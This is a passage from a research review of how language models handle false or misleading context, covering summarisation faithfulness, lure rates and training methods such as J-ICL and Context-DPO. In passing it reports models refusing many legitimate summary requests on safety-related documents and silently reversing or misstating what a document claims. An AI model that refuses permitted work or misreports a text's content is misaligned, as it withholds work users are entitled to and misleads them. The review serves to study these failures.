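These rates can't be compared with lure rates because many of the "fooled" answers were abstentions. When all three passages had been altered, the model abstained in 62.9 percent of runs and repeated an altered detail in 15.2 percent. The categories also overlap, since more than half of the answers that repeated an altered detail included a statement that the passages were insufficient. An abstention therefore doesn't mean that the model had detected the falsehood.

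The paper attributes the damage to a rule that makes the passages "the only thing the model is permitted to believe". That is plausible, but the experiment did not test altered passages without the rule. The models in the previous experiment had no such rule and still accepted most false passages, so the rule may have added little.

### An instruction to report what a document claims

Sometimes the user wants a summary of a false document, and the model has to report the claim without correcting it. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents to test this. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which each presents as the finding of a large scientific study. One claim is meant to agree with the model's beliefs and the other to conflict with them. The claims range from arithmetic to vaccine myths and racist stereotypes.

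The models had to summarise each document in one sentence. Another language model judged the summary faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, with or without a separate note that the claim is false. If $F$ is the share of faithful summaries, the main measure is

$$\text{FaithGap} = F_{\text{agreeing}} - F_{\text{conflicting}}$$

With the plain prompt, the gap was positive in all 22 models tested. It ranged from 3.8 points in an early version of Tulu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, to 32.3 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all the summaries of agreeing documents were faithful, so the models could do the task. They also faithfully summarised political and historical claims, on which they presumably had no firm beliefs.

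The score treats a refusal, which is inconvenient, the same as a reversed summary, which misinforms the reader about what the document says. On documents about safety-related topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6 percent of the time and reversed the claim without saying so in 1.3 percent of cases. One large Tulu 3 model reversed the claim in 46.9 percent of cases.

Zahraei and colleagues then instructed fifteen of the models to "report ONLY what the document states" and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. The median improvement in faithfulness on conflicting documents was 8.8 points. GPT-4o rose from 78.6 to 96.1 percent and DeepSeek-V3 from 83.2 to 97.0, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose only from 66.7 to 75.5.

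The paper reports that the instruction made five models worse. Gemma 3 12B fell by 6.6 points and Tulu 3 8B by 5.2, but the other three changed by only 2.1, 0.3 and 0.0 points. Overall, the instruction helped ten models, clearly hurt two and left three about the same.

Zahraei and colleagues attribute Gemma's loss of faithfulness to the instruction's ban on added judgement. With the plain prompt, Gemma often reported a prejudiced claim and then noted separately that it was false, which counts as faithful. Under the ban, these notes disappeared, and faithfulness on documents about social groups fell from 86.9 to 60.6 percent. But the ban can't be the whole explanation. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 used such notes even more often, and the same instruction raised its faithfulness on those documents from 82.6 to 93.6 percent. Without the notes, the larger model mostly reported the claim plainly,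 while the smaller one more often distorted or avoided it. An instruction that allowed a separate note might have avoided the problem, but the researchers didn't test one.

A few failures persisted even in models that improved. One document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. Despite the instruction, GPT-4o wrote that the study had found consistent evidence refuting this claim.

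### Step-by-step prompting in summaries

The same models were also asked to think step by step about what each document claimed before summarising it. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that this makes models less faithful. The gap widened in 17 of the 22 models, but by about a point or less in five of those. The largest increase was in Llama 3.1 70B, from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

Step-by-step prompting changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's results the most, although the gap between conflicting and agreeing documents stayed almost the same. Faithful summaries fell by similar amounts for both, from 66.7 to 10.3 percent for conflicting documents and from 99.0 to 42.4 percent for agreeing ones. Claude often reasoned that the document was fabricated or satirical and summarised it that way. The documents were in fact fabricated, from templates that described a study without giving any data. It was therefore reasonable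 to doubt them, even though the resulting summaries were not what the prompt had asked for.

Step-by-step prompting had the opposite effect on real documents. On 328 health misinformation posts from Reddit, it reduced unfaithful summaries in all seven models tested, from an average of 40.9 to 30.5 percent. The posts were short and informal, and they had no matching true versions, so the experiment could not measure the gap in faithfulness between true and false documents. Still, the result is good evidence against the general conclusion that reasoning makes summaries less faithful. The effect of reasoning may depend on whether the document contains reasons to doubt it.

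### Changing the training or the activations instead

The same study compared checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) to find when the gap develops. The gap grew most during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as better. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, it rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points at this stage. Safety training seems to be only part of the cause. When the researchers trained a similar model without the safety data, the gap on safety-related documents fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points, but the gap on factual and mathematical documents rose from 20.8 to 25.0.

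Zahraei and colleagues then repeated the preference stage of training for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, using 1,119 pairs that marked faithful summaries of conflicting documents as better. Faithfulness on conflicting documents rose from 74.1 to 86.7 percent, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The instruction raised the original model's faithfulness on these documents only to 75.9 percent. GPT-4o, however, gained more from the instruction than Tulu did from retraining. The researchers did not check whether the retrained model had become less safe or less capable.

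They also edited the activations (internal numerical states) of Gemma 3 27B as it read a document. They found a direction in those activations that distinguished conflicting documents from agreeing ones, and removed it. In 30 selected safety-related cases, 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries became faithful, while 1 of the 18 faithful ones became unfaithful. Under a second scoring method, the effect was smaller, with 4 of 6 unfaithful summaries corrected. In another test with 100 documents, pushing the activations along a related direction raised faithfulness from 76 to 93 percent, but the benefit collapsed when the push was about twice as strong as the best setting. These edits require access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

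### Misinformation from the user

Like direct preference optimization, instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, affects how models treat context. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*. They paired multiple-choice questions with persuasive paragraphs for wrong answers. One paragraph argues that Virginia was the first US state because Jamestown dates from 1607, although the correct answer is Delaware. Their measure is equivalent to the lure rate.

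The researchers put the paragraph either in a separate user message or in an earlier message attributed to the assistant. The table gives lure rates in percent on Natural Questions for four open models, before and after instruction tuning.

| Model | From the user, before | From the user, after | From the assistant, before | From the assistant, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3 | 77.3 | 66.4 | 47.0 |
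| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.7 | 92.4 | 65.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6 | 84.3 | 62.4 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 86.0 |

Before instruction tuning, all four models were more easily misled by the assistant's message than by the user's. Afterwards, three of them were more easily misled by the user's. Han and colleagues describe this as a shift in susceptibility from the assistant to the user, but on these questions that description fits only Llama 3 8B well. The other models became easier to mislead with either message, and the difference between the two became small.

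The comparison is also imperfect. Models without instruction tuning have no standard chat format, so the researchers had to invent speaker labels, and each version of a model could answer a different set of questions unaided. Even so, lure rates from the user's message rose by at least 16 points in all four models. Training that makes a model obey instructions about its context may also make it more likely to accept the user's claims.

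### A warning that the document may be wrong

Han and colleagues also used the system prompt to instruct the model to "choose the option based on your own knowledge" if the document appeared to contain incorrect information. On Natural Questions, this instruction lowered the lure rate by an average of 69.1 percent in GPT-4o and 20.1 percent in GPT-4o mini, but had almost no effect on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

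The paper reports these reductions in percentage points, but its formula calculates them as relative changes. GPT-4o's lure rate started between 27.6 and 55.6 percent, depending on where the misinformation appeared, so it could not have fallen by 69.1 points. GPT-4o mini's started between 69.7 and 81.7 percent, so after a fall of about a fifth, the model still gave the wrong answer on roughly 60 percent of the questions.

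Han and colleagues suggest that proprietary models follow system prompts more strictly. Differences in knowledge could also explain the pattern. The warning applies only if the document seems wrong, and a model can judge that only if it has a reasonably firm idea of the right answer. Without any document, GPT-4o answered 93.5 percent of these questions correctly, GPT-4o mini 78.3 percent and the open models between 59.9 and 64.2 percent. The warning's effect followed the same order. A weaker model's correct unaided answers also include more lucky guesses, which a persuasive document can change more easily. The experiment compared only small open models with two proprietary ones, so it can't separate these explanations. The prompt also prohibited explanations and required an answer, so the models could neither write out a check of the document nor abstain.

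When a document is relevant to the question but false, the warning tells the model to fall back on its own knowledge, while the instruction from Wang and colleagues forbids it to correct the document. A developer has to choose between them based on whether the model's knowledge or the documents are more reliable for the questions users are likely to ask. Neither instruction can give the model the knowledge it needs to tell whether a passage is true.

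## Experiments that retrain the model

Retraining can make a model rely more on its context or more on what it has already learned, depending on which answers the training rewards. Some common methods make models follow misleading demonstrations more often, and others make them ignore context they should use.

### Training models to follow demonstrations

*MetaICL* (2021) introduced a way to train models to learn better from examples in the prompt. Each training step draws a task and several examples of it, say 17. The first 16 go into the prompt with their answers, and the model learns to answer the last one. After training on many tasks, the model can learn from prompt examples of a task it has never seen.

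*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trains models on in-context examples whose labels have been replaced with arbitrary symbols. A model can guess what the label "positive" means for a film review without seeing any examples, but it has to work out the meaning of an arbitrary symbol from the examples. Symbol-tuned models also became much better at following reversed labels, an ability that instruction tuning had weakened, even though their training included none.

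That study counted following reversed labels as a success, but the same behavior is an error on FakeContext-Bench because the demonstrations there teach a false rule about the world. Li and colleagues, who built that benchmark, applied both methods to four models, using the same underlying tasks. The table gives Reality Rates in percent.

| Model | Before training | MetaICL | Symbol Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
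| Qwen3-4B | 27.66 | 22.89 | 26.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.51 | 24.26 | 9.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.12 | 22.32 | 8.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.50 | 4.28 | 20.25 |

Both methods raised every model's score on ICLEval, a test of copying and of learning rules from valid examples. Both also lowered every Reality Rate, though sometimes only slightly.

Symbol Tuning did the most harm to the models whose ICLEval scores it improved most. It raised the scores of the two larger Qwen models by about 5 points and those of the other two models by less than 1.5. In Qwen3-8B, answers that followed the false rule mostly replaced correct ones, rising from 60.74 to 74.94 percent while correct answers fell from 23.06 to 8.11 percent.

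The Reality Rate overstates MetaICL's effect on the Qwen models. Their share of correct answers changed by less than 2 percentage points. The share that followed the false rule rose by 5.80 to 14.37 points, mostly replacing answers that had matched neither rule. The training seems to have made these models better at working out a rule, true or false, without making them much worse at the science. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers fell from 17.66 to 3.14 percent, and most of the lost correct answers were replaced by ones that matched neither rule.

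### Instruction tuning and the fall in context-following

Ordinary instruction tuning can push a model to rely on its parametric knowledge instead of the context. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested three open models of about 7 billion parameters over the course of instruction tuning. They checked whether the models would follow false biographies and invented world events, and asked them to complete quotations with altered endings, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy".

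Context-following rose and then fell. In Llama 2 7B, it went from about 30 to 60 percent and back to around 35, while scores on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading kept improving. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training data once, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation. Telling the models to prioritize the context did not prevent the fall.

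To find out why Llama 2 came to rely less on passages about capitals, the researchers trained it on versions of Alpaca, a common instruction dataset, with different parts removed. The decline persisted when they removed every example that mentioned a country or its capital, and when they kept only the examples that came with context, about 30 percent of the dataset. The decline nearly disappeared when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the context.

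A training example might summarize Lionel Messi's career and ask which country he plays for. The model can answer from the passage or from memory, and training rewards both equally. Factual demonstrations in a prompt have the same weakness. Early in training, the model makes its largest errors on examples that it can't answer without the context, so it learns to use the context. Once it handles those well, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples it can answer from memory, and training starts to favor memory.

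Goyal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simplified model with one layer. Let $p_c$ be the probability of the context's answer and $p_a$ that of the remembered answer after $t$ training steps. Then the share

$$M(t) = \frac{p_c(t)}{p_c(t) + p_a(t)}$$

is higher after the first step than before training, and lower again after the second. The proof depends on strong simplifying assumptions, so the better evidence about real models comes from the filtering experiments.

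Context-following rose during training before it fell, and Llama 2 7B still ended slightly above its starting point. A study that compared the model only before and after training would have found a small rise. This may explain the apparent conflict with Han and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning made models easier to mislead.

When researchers added counterfactual examples to the training data, equal to 10 percent of the size of the Alpaca dataset, the model followed false biographies more often but did no better on the altered quotations. Its accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test with true passages, dropped from 76 to 62 percent. The researchers suggest that the added examples discouraged the model from giving true answers. Zhou and colleagues found no such side effect when they gave GPT-3.5 counterfactual demonstrations in its prompt and tested it on true passages, so the risk may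 be specific to training.

*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that examples whose answers depend on context are rare in three instruction datasets. To address this, the paper adds a special marker to those examples during training. The trained models relied more on the context when the prompt included the marker, but developers still have to decide when to include it.

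### Teaching a model when a demonstrated rule applies

Li and colleagues designed a method called Jurisdiction In-Context Learning (J-ICL) to teach models to learn a rule from demonstrations and to judge whether it applies to the question. Each training episode contains a statement about the rule, several demonstrations, a question and a target answer.

In one set of episodes, the model counts letters. In the version where the demonstrated rule applies, the prompt specifies ordinary counting, and the three demonstrations give the correct counts of 4, 4 and 1. The question is how often "a" occurs in "a man is sitting in a chair with girl dolls all around him", and the target is 6. In the version where the rule doesn't apply, the user describes a private correction that adds one to every count but has not replaced the standard rule. The demonstrations show 5, 5 and 2. Following them would give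 7, but the target is still 6.

The researchers produced the false rules automatically, for example by adding one or two to a number or reversing a list. They built 16,875 groups of matched episodes, each with one applicable version and up to three inapplicable ones.

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the target. For a prompt $p$ and a target answer made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, it is

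$$\ell(p, y) = -\sum_m \log P(y_m \mid p, y_{<m})$$

The loss is zero when the model gives the right answer a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. It covers only the final answer, so the model gets no label for whether the rule applies and no worked reasoning to imitate.

The full objective combines three averages of this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} + w_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}} + w_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{inapplicable}}$$

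The first term uses single episodes in which the rule applies, to preserve the general skill of learning from examples. The second uses matched pairs that ask the same question under an applicable rule and an inapplicable one. The third uses pairs in which neither rule applies, but which differ in the false rule, its description or the arrangement of the demonstrations. The weights start at 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35 and end at about 0.53, 0.09 and 0.39.

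The table shows results in percent before and after J-ICL.

| Model | ICLEval | Correct answer | Follows the false rule | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.21 → 73.14 | 20.60 → 22.89 | 53.89 → 60.54 | 27.66 → 27.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.66 → 76.03 | 23.06 → 28.86 | 60.74 → 56.14 | 27.51 → 33.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.25 → 78.38 | 19.29 → 32.26 | 60.66 → 55.23 | 24.12 → 36.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.31 → 69.25 | 17.66 → 33.40 | 68.49 → 43.69 | 20.50 → 43.33 |

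J-ICL produced the highest ICLEval score of any method on all four models and raised the Reality Rate on three. Qwen3-4B gave slightly more correct answers but also more answers that followed the false rule, so its Reality Rate did not improve. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which improved most, followed the false rule more often than it answered correctly.

The training prompts are easier than the test. The letter-counting prompt includes an explicit instruction to use ordinary counting, whereas FakeContext-Bench prompts contain no statement that the user's rule is false and no instruction to ignore it. J-ICL may therefore partly teach models to follow statements about which rule applies. The benchmark gains show that the training helps on prompts without such an instruction, though some training episodes also contained a confidently stated personal theory, much like those in the test.

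Two further checks on Qwen3-8B make it less likely that the trained model relies on simple shortcuts. Li and colleagues reworded the benchmark's opening statements in three ways, using templates absent from the training data, and J-ICL still raised the Reality Rate by 3.21 to 7.20 points. They also wrote two versions of the same rule, one describing it as private and the other as official, and stated in both that it applied. The trained model gave the same answer to both versions 96.77 percent of the time, so it had not just learned to reject any rule described as private.

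### The effect of the data and the effect of pairing

J-ICL adds new examples and presents them in matched pairs. To separate the effects of these two changes, Li and colleagues trained more versions of Qwen3-8B with parts of the method removed.

| Training | ICLEval | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.66 | 27.51 |
| Full J-ICL | 76.03 | 33.95 |
| Same episodes, sampled independently | 71.94 | 32.66 |
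| No mixed pairs | 73.14 | 31.11 |
| No inapplicable pairs | 74.36 | 26.22 |
| No inapplicable episodes at all | 74.66 | 17.25 |

Nearly all the resistance to misleading context comes from the training data. When that data included no episodes in which the rule fails to apply, the Reality Rate was 16.70 points below full J-ICL and about 10 below the untrained model. Training on the same episodes as full J-ICL, but without pairing them, recovered 15.41 of those 16.70 points. The remaining difference of 1.29 points is small enough to be chance. Pairing had a clearer effect on ICLEval, where it raised the score by about 4 points.

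The 7.73-point loss from removing the inapplicable pairs is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues take it as evidence that varying the false rule makes the model more robust. But removing those pairs also cut inapplicable episodes from roughly 40 percent of the objective to between 4 and 7 percent, so much of the loss could come from having fewer of them. Even with that small share, the Reality Rate was 9 points higher than with none, which suggests that a modest number of corrective examples may prevent much of the damage from ordinary training on demonstrations.

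### The cost of more resistance

Training Qwen3-4B more heavily to resist misleading context made it worse at learning from valid examples. When Li and colleagues raised the share of inapplicable training units from 40 to 60 percent, the Reality Rate rose from 27.43 to 34.71 percent. But the ICLEval score fell by 10.25 points to 62.89 percent, below the model's 67.21 percent before this training.

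Doubling the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, raised the Reality Rate by 11.32 points and lowered the ICLEval score by 7.85. The missing gain on Qwen3-4B is therefore partly due to the settings. Li and colleagues chose the ones that best preserved ordinary learning from examples, and a developer who cared more about resistance could choose others. The size of the trade-off between resistance and learning from examples is uncertain, though, because the results did not change smoothly. A 20 percent share of inapplicable units gave a slightly higher Reality Rate and a much lower ICLEval score than a 40 percent share.

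### Training that rewards only context-following

Other methods treat the context as correct and train the model to follow it. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, used direct preference optimization for this purpose. They took chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and changed some of them. One edited passage makes the English footballer Bobby Moore an American and names Željko Komšić as the president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. The preferred response, $y_w$, reasons from the passage to Komšić, and the rejected one, $y_l$, reasons from the real facts to Charles III. For a prompt $x$, let $g(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$:

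$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss, averaged over the training pairs, compares this gain for the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives probabilities under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives probabilities under the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

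The table shows how often, as a percentage, four models gave the passage's answer to questions about a single altered fact. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the preferred responses without showing it the rejected ones.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
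| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

The gains were also large when the passage altered every fact in a chain, but the trained models still gave the passage's answer only 46.7 to 54.9 percent of the time.

Bi and colleagues checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and accuracy changed by about two points at most. This suggests that the models kept their knowledge. But the questions came without passages, and the study did not measure whether the models would still use that knowledge when a passage was wrong. Every training pair rewarded the passage's answer, so the data never taught the models to reject one. *Don't Pick a Winner* similarly criticizes existing methods in general for choosing a direction before seeing the question.

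The benefit also varies between models. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reran Context-DPO on newer models and counted answers that exactly matched the passage's. On questions about a single altered fact, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 49.0 to 76.7 percent, while Qwen3-8B went from 64.2 to 63.9. Three other training methods raised Qwen3-8B to between 83.7 and 94.3 percent, so the model could learn to follow the passage. These tests also measured only whether models followed the context.

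### Instruction tuning with and without passages

Bi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning isn't enough to teach context-following, but Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, got large gains from it. They trained two versions of each model on the same 29,000 examples, one with relevant passages and one without. On questions with counterfactual passages, the Llama 2 7B version trained with passages scored 75.1 percent, and the version trained without them scored 54.1. The scores were 72.3 and 60.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 71.0 and 58.2 for Qwen2.5 7B.

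In both versions, the loss covered only the response. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found that when the loss also covered the passages, the model tended to memorise them and was worse at using passages at test time.

The models trained with passages did worse on questions that came without one. Lee and colleagues suspected that these models had stored less of what they read, and tested this by training on false facts. Models that saw the false answers without passages forgot more of their earlier knowledge and memorised more of the falsehoods than models that saw them with matching passages. This favors using passages when training on counterfactual examples. However, it doesn't make the models resistant to misleading passages, since those trained with passages also scored higher whenever the test passage supported a false answer and the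 researchers counted that answer as correct.

As a practical solution, Lee and colleagues kept both versions and chose between them based on whether a question came with a passage. This worked better than training one model on a mixture. But the choice depends only on whether a passage is present, so a question with a misleading passage would go to the version more likely to follow it. They did not measure how often that version would be misled.

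Training on passages can also make a model worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning the chat model Vicuna 7B on tasks that depend on context made its answers more faithful to the supplied text but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9 percent. The drop was partly due to shorter answers. Among answers of similar length, it was 22.0 percent.

### Training on both correct and wrong passages

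A model can learn to resist wrong passages if its training includes them and rewards the true answer. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested this with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 7B, using Bi and colleagues' multi-step questions. It compared GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with Knowledgeable-R1, which puts more emphasis on parametric knowledge. Before training, the model answered 65.68 percent of the questions correctly with a correct passage and 13.47 percent with a wrong one. The table gives the percentages after training.

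| Wrong passages in training | GRPO, correct passage | GRPO, wrong passage | Knowledgeable-R1, correct passage | Knowledgeable-R1, wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.60 | 14.31 | 72.11 | 17.34 |
| 25% | 74.92 | 20.03 | 73.76 | 29.29 |
| 50% | 77.56 | 26.94 | 75.08 | 43.94 |

GRPO and Knowledgeable-R1 both improved accuracy with correct and with wrong passages. Knowledgeable-R1 scored at most 2.5 points lower than GRPO with correct passages and, when half the training passages were wrong, 17 points higher with wrong ones. This is a much better trade-off than Qwen3-4B's, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

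The paper argues that the gain with only 1 percent wrong passages shows that the model learned to recognise unreliable context rather than learning how often context is wrong. But that gain was 3.87 points, compared with 30.47 when half the passages were wrong, so the mix of training data matters a great deal. The improvement with correct passages is better evidence that the model did not simply learn to ignore them. However, a correct passage often agrees with what the model had already learned, so these scores don't measure how well it would use a passage that corrects something it had learned wrongly.

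*Parameters vs. Context* (2026) also trains models on conflicting passages, rewarding the correct answer and making the incorrect candidate less likely. Its method, TRACE, also penalizes empty or cut-off answers. The paper reports better resistance to misleading passages and fewer incomplete answers.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on new problems

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared how well two kinds of training teach a habit that extends beyond the training examples. They used questions about what a program would have returned if one input had been different.

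One of the programs takes a visible input $x$ and a hidden whole number $r$ between 2 and 8. If $x$ is 15 or less, it returns $r - x$. If $x$ is larger, it returns $x + r$ when $r$ is below 5 and $r \times x$ otherwise. The model might be told that the program returned −4 when $x$ was 10, then asked what it would have returned if $x$ had been 20. The model first has to infer that $r$ was 6, then keep that value while changing $x$ to 20, which gives $6 \times 20 = 120$.

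The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models on programs with simple if-else conditions. Supervised fine-tuning had them imitate a larger model's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewarded them only for getting the final answer exactly right. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on programs like those in training and on three unfamiliar kinds.

| Model | Training | If-else | Longer if-else | Several hidden values | While loops |
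|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 5.3 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.5B | Supervised | 44.4 | 32.0 | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.5B | Reinforcement | 20.2 | 39.6 | 25.2 | 4.2 |
| 3B | None | 11.8 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 3B | Supervised | 53.2 | 34.7 | 21.6 | 2.2 |
| 3B | Reinforcement | 55.2 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 10.5 |
| 7B | None | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| 7B | Supervised | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| 7B | Reinforcement | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

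Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning generalises poorly and reinforcement learning generalises well. The evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better is convincing, since it did better on every unfamiliar kind of program and improved all three models on mathematical word problems, where supervised fine-tuning did not help. But supervised fine-tuning did carry over to longer programs and to programs with several hidden values, and failed mainly on while loops and the word problems. Even after reinforcement learning, the models were still wrong on about nine in ten of the programs with while loops.

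The smallest model gained much less from reinforcement learning on the familiar programs than from supervised fine-tuning. It had solved only 5.3 percent of them before training, so it may have produced too few correct answers to reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes evidence that reinforcement learning improves a model's first answer but rarely enables it to solve problems that the original model couldn't solve even in many attempts. A model that almost never resists a false passage could have the same problem, and might first need examples to imitate.

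The programs involve no knowledge conflict, because the models had no stored facts about them. Asking where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy comes closer to such a conflict. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* reports that simple fine-tuning can be ineffective at teaching this kind of reasoning and often damages the stored knowledge. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning would avoid that damage, because Vashishtha and colleagues tested it only where the models had no relevant stored knowledge.

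## Experiments that set prompting against fine-tuning on the same task

Five studies tested both prompting and fine-tuning on the same task, giving the most direct comparison of the two. Two, by Minder and colleagues and Yamin and colleagues, examine knowledge conflicts, and the other three examine contradictions between passages in the same prompt. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is newer than GPT-5, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The reasons one method beat another are more likely to apply to newer models.

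### Ten demonstrations against 2,048 training examples

Minder and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a false passage, a question and an instruction to either follow or ignore the passage. A language model wrote the passages, which covered 23 kinds of fact, such as capital cities and product manufacturers. They fine-tuned one version of Llama on 2,048 examples and gave the other ten examples from the same training set in its prompt.

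On new questions of the same kind, ten demonstrations reached about 88 percent pair accuracy (right under both instructions), and fine-tuning on two hundred times as many examples reached about 90. Elsewhere, the paper puts the fine-tuned model at 95 percent, which would widen the gap from about two points to seven. Adjusting the model's internal activity instead raised pair accuracy to 73 percent, clearly above its level with no intervention.

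Fine-tuning had a larger advantage on questions that needed an extra step. In one example, the context places London in France and Tunis in the same country as London, and the question is which country Tunis is in. The answer is France according to the context and Tunisia according to parametric knowledge. On such questions, pair accuracy fell sharply with demonstrations but only mildly with fine-tuning. Neither the demonstrations nor the training data included questions of this kind, so a closer match to the test can't explain the difference. The five studies contain no better evidence that fine-tuning can teach something more general than its examples.

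Both methods did much worse on arithmetic. In this task, the context changes the value of a number in the problem, for example by stating that 5 = 9, and the question asks for (5 + 1)/2. The answer is 3 if the model ignores the context and 5 if the model follows it. Minder and colleagues note that models were generally better at following the context when it stated the answer outright than when it changed only an intermediate value.

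The benefit of fine-tuning also varied between models. Mistral 7B lost much of its accuracy on both the two-step questions and the arithmetic, while Gemma 2 9B lost little on the two-step questions. The wording of the instruction mattered too. Some prompts replaced the sentence about following or ignoring the context with a number, such as "Context weight: 0.00". Llama did well with written instructions after training on the numbers, but did worse with the numbers after training on written instructions.

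The prompts told the model to answer with only one word, which ruled out written reasoning on the two-step questions, where it seems most likely to help. The experiment therefore compares demonstrations with fine-tuning but does not test chain-of-thought prompting. Some passages may also have made it too easy for a model to appear to ignore them. One falsely presents Pasi Rautiainen as a citizen of Tunisia but also calls him "Finnish-born", so a model could find the answer "Finland" in the text it was supposed to ignore.

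### Causes that contradict what the model knows

Yamin and colleagues compared direct questions, step-by-step prompting and fine-tuning on GPT-4o. They also tested GPT-5 with thinking, which they could not fine-tune. Each prompt asked the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. The assumption had one of four relations to what the model already knew:

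- It could repeat a known fact, such as that heavy rain causes flooding. All versions scored between 90 and 100 percent.
- It could add a new one, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables. The model then had to judge whether rain improves Timmy's health. Fine-tuned GPT-4o scored about 90 percent and the other versions between 60 and 75.
- It could contradict known facts, such as by stating that heavy rain makes deserts expand. The question was whether rain promotes the growth of cacti. All versions scored near 50 percent, the level of chance, and fine-tuning helped only slightly.
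- It could be irrelevant. All versions did well. Fine-tuning improved on both GPT-4o prompts, and GPT-5 was almost perfect.

The failure on contradictions is surprising because GPT-5.5 almost always followed a contradicting sentence in Jeripity Venkata's test. But in that test, the model could copy its answer from the sentence. Here a model has to accept the false premise and combine it with a true fact from memory, much like in the two-step questions and arithmetic that Minder and colleagues used. GPT-5's result suggests that a thinking mode does not make a model combine the two reliably.

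Some of the questions are also doubtful. A language model generated the chains of events, including deliberately absurd ones such as cancer leading to a longer life. A model could reasonably answer that heavy rain would harm cacti even if the deserts that suit them somehow expanded. Scores near 50 percent don't show whether a model was guessing, because a model that always answered "no" would also score 50 percent if half the correct answers were "yes". The paper reports that responses sometimes relied on stored facts and sometimes on supplied ones.

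Fine-tuning used 160 examples with written reasoning, so the fine-tuned model had both extra training and practice at writing out its reasoning. The two prompts also differed in more than the request for step-by-step reasoning, because only the direct prompt invited the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context". Most importantly, the researchers never tried putting demonstrations in the prompt. A few of the 160 examples might have produced much of the gain on new facts.

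Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, except that fine-tuning lowered its accuracy when the premise was irrelevant. The small transformers that the same team trained from scratch had this problem too.

### Reporting both answers and naming the sources

When documents disagree, a model can report each answer and name the document that supports it. Shaier, Kobren and Ogren (2024), in *Adaptive Question Answering*, tested whether models could learn to do this. One question asks who played Warden Hodges in the British comedy *Dad's Army*. One document names Bill Pertwee and another names Martin Savage, and the model should attribute each name to the right document. An answer from a deliberately altered document also counts as correct, so the scores measure whether a model reports all the answers, not whether it resists misleading ones.

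Fine-tuning used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added components and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training ran for up to 1,000 steps with four examples per step, while the prompts contained one to five examples. The table covers Llama 2 7B. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model gave at least two correct answers, and the second is its citation accuracy. Both few-shot prompts in the table contained three examples.

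| Test | No examples | Demonstrations | Demonstrations with reasoning | Fine-tuning |
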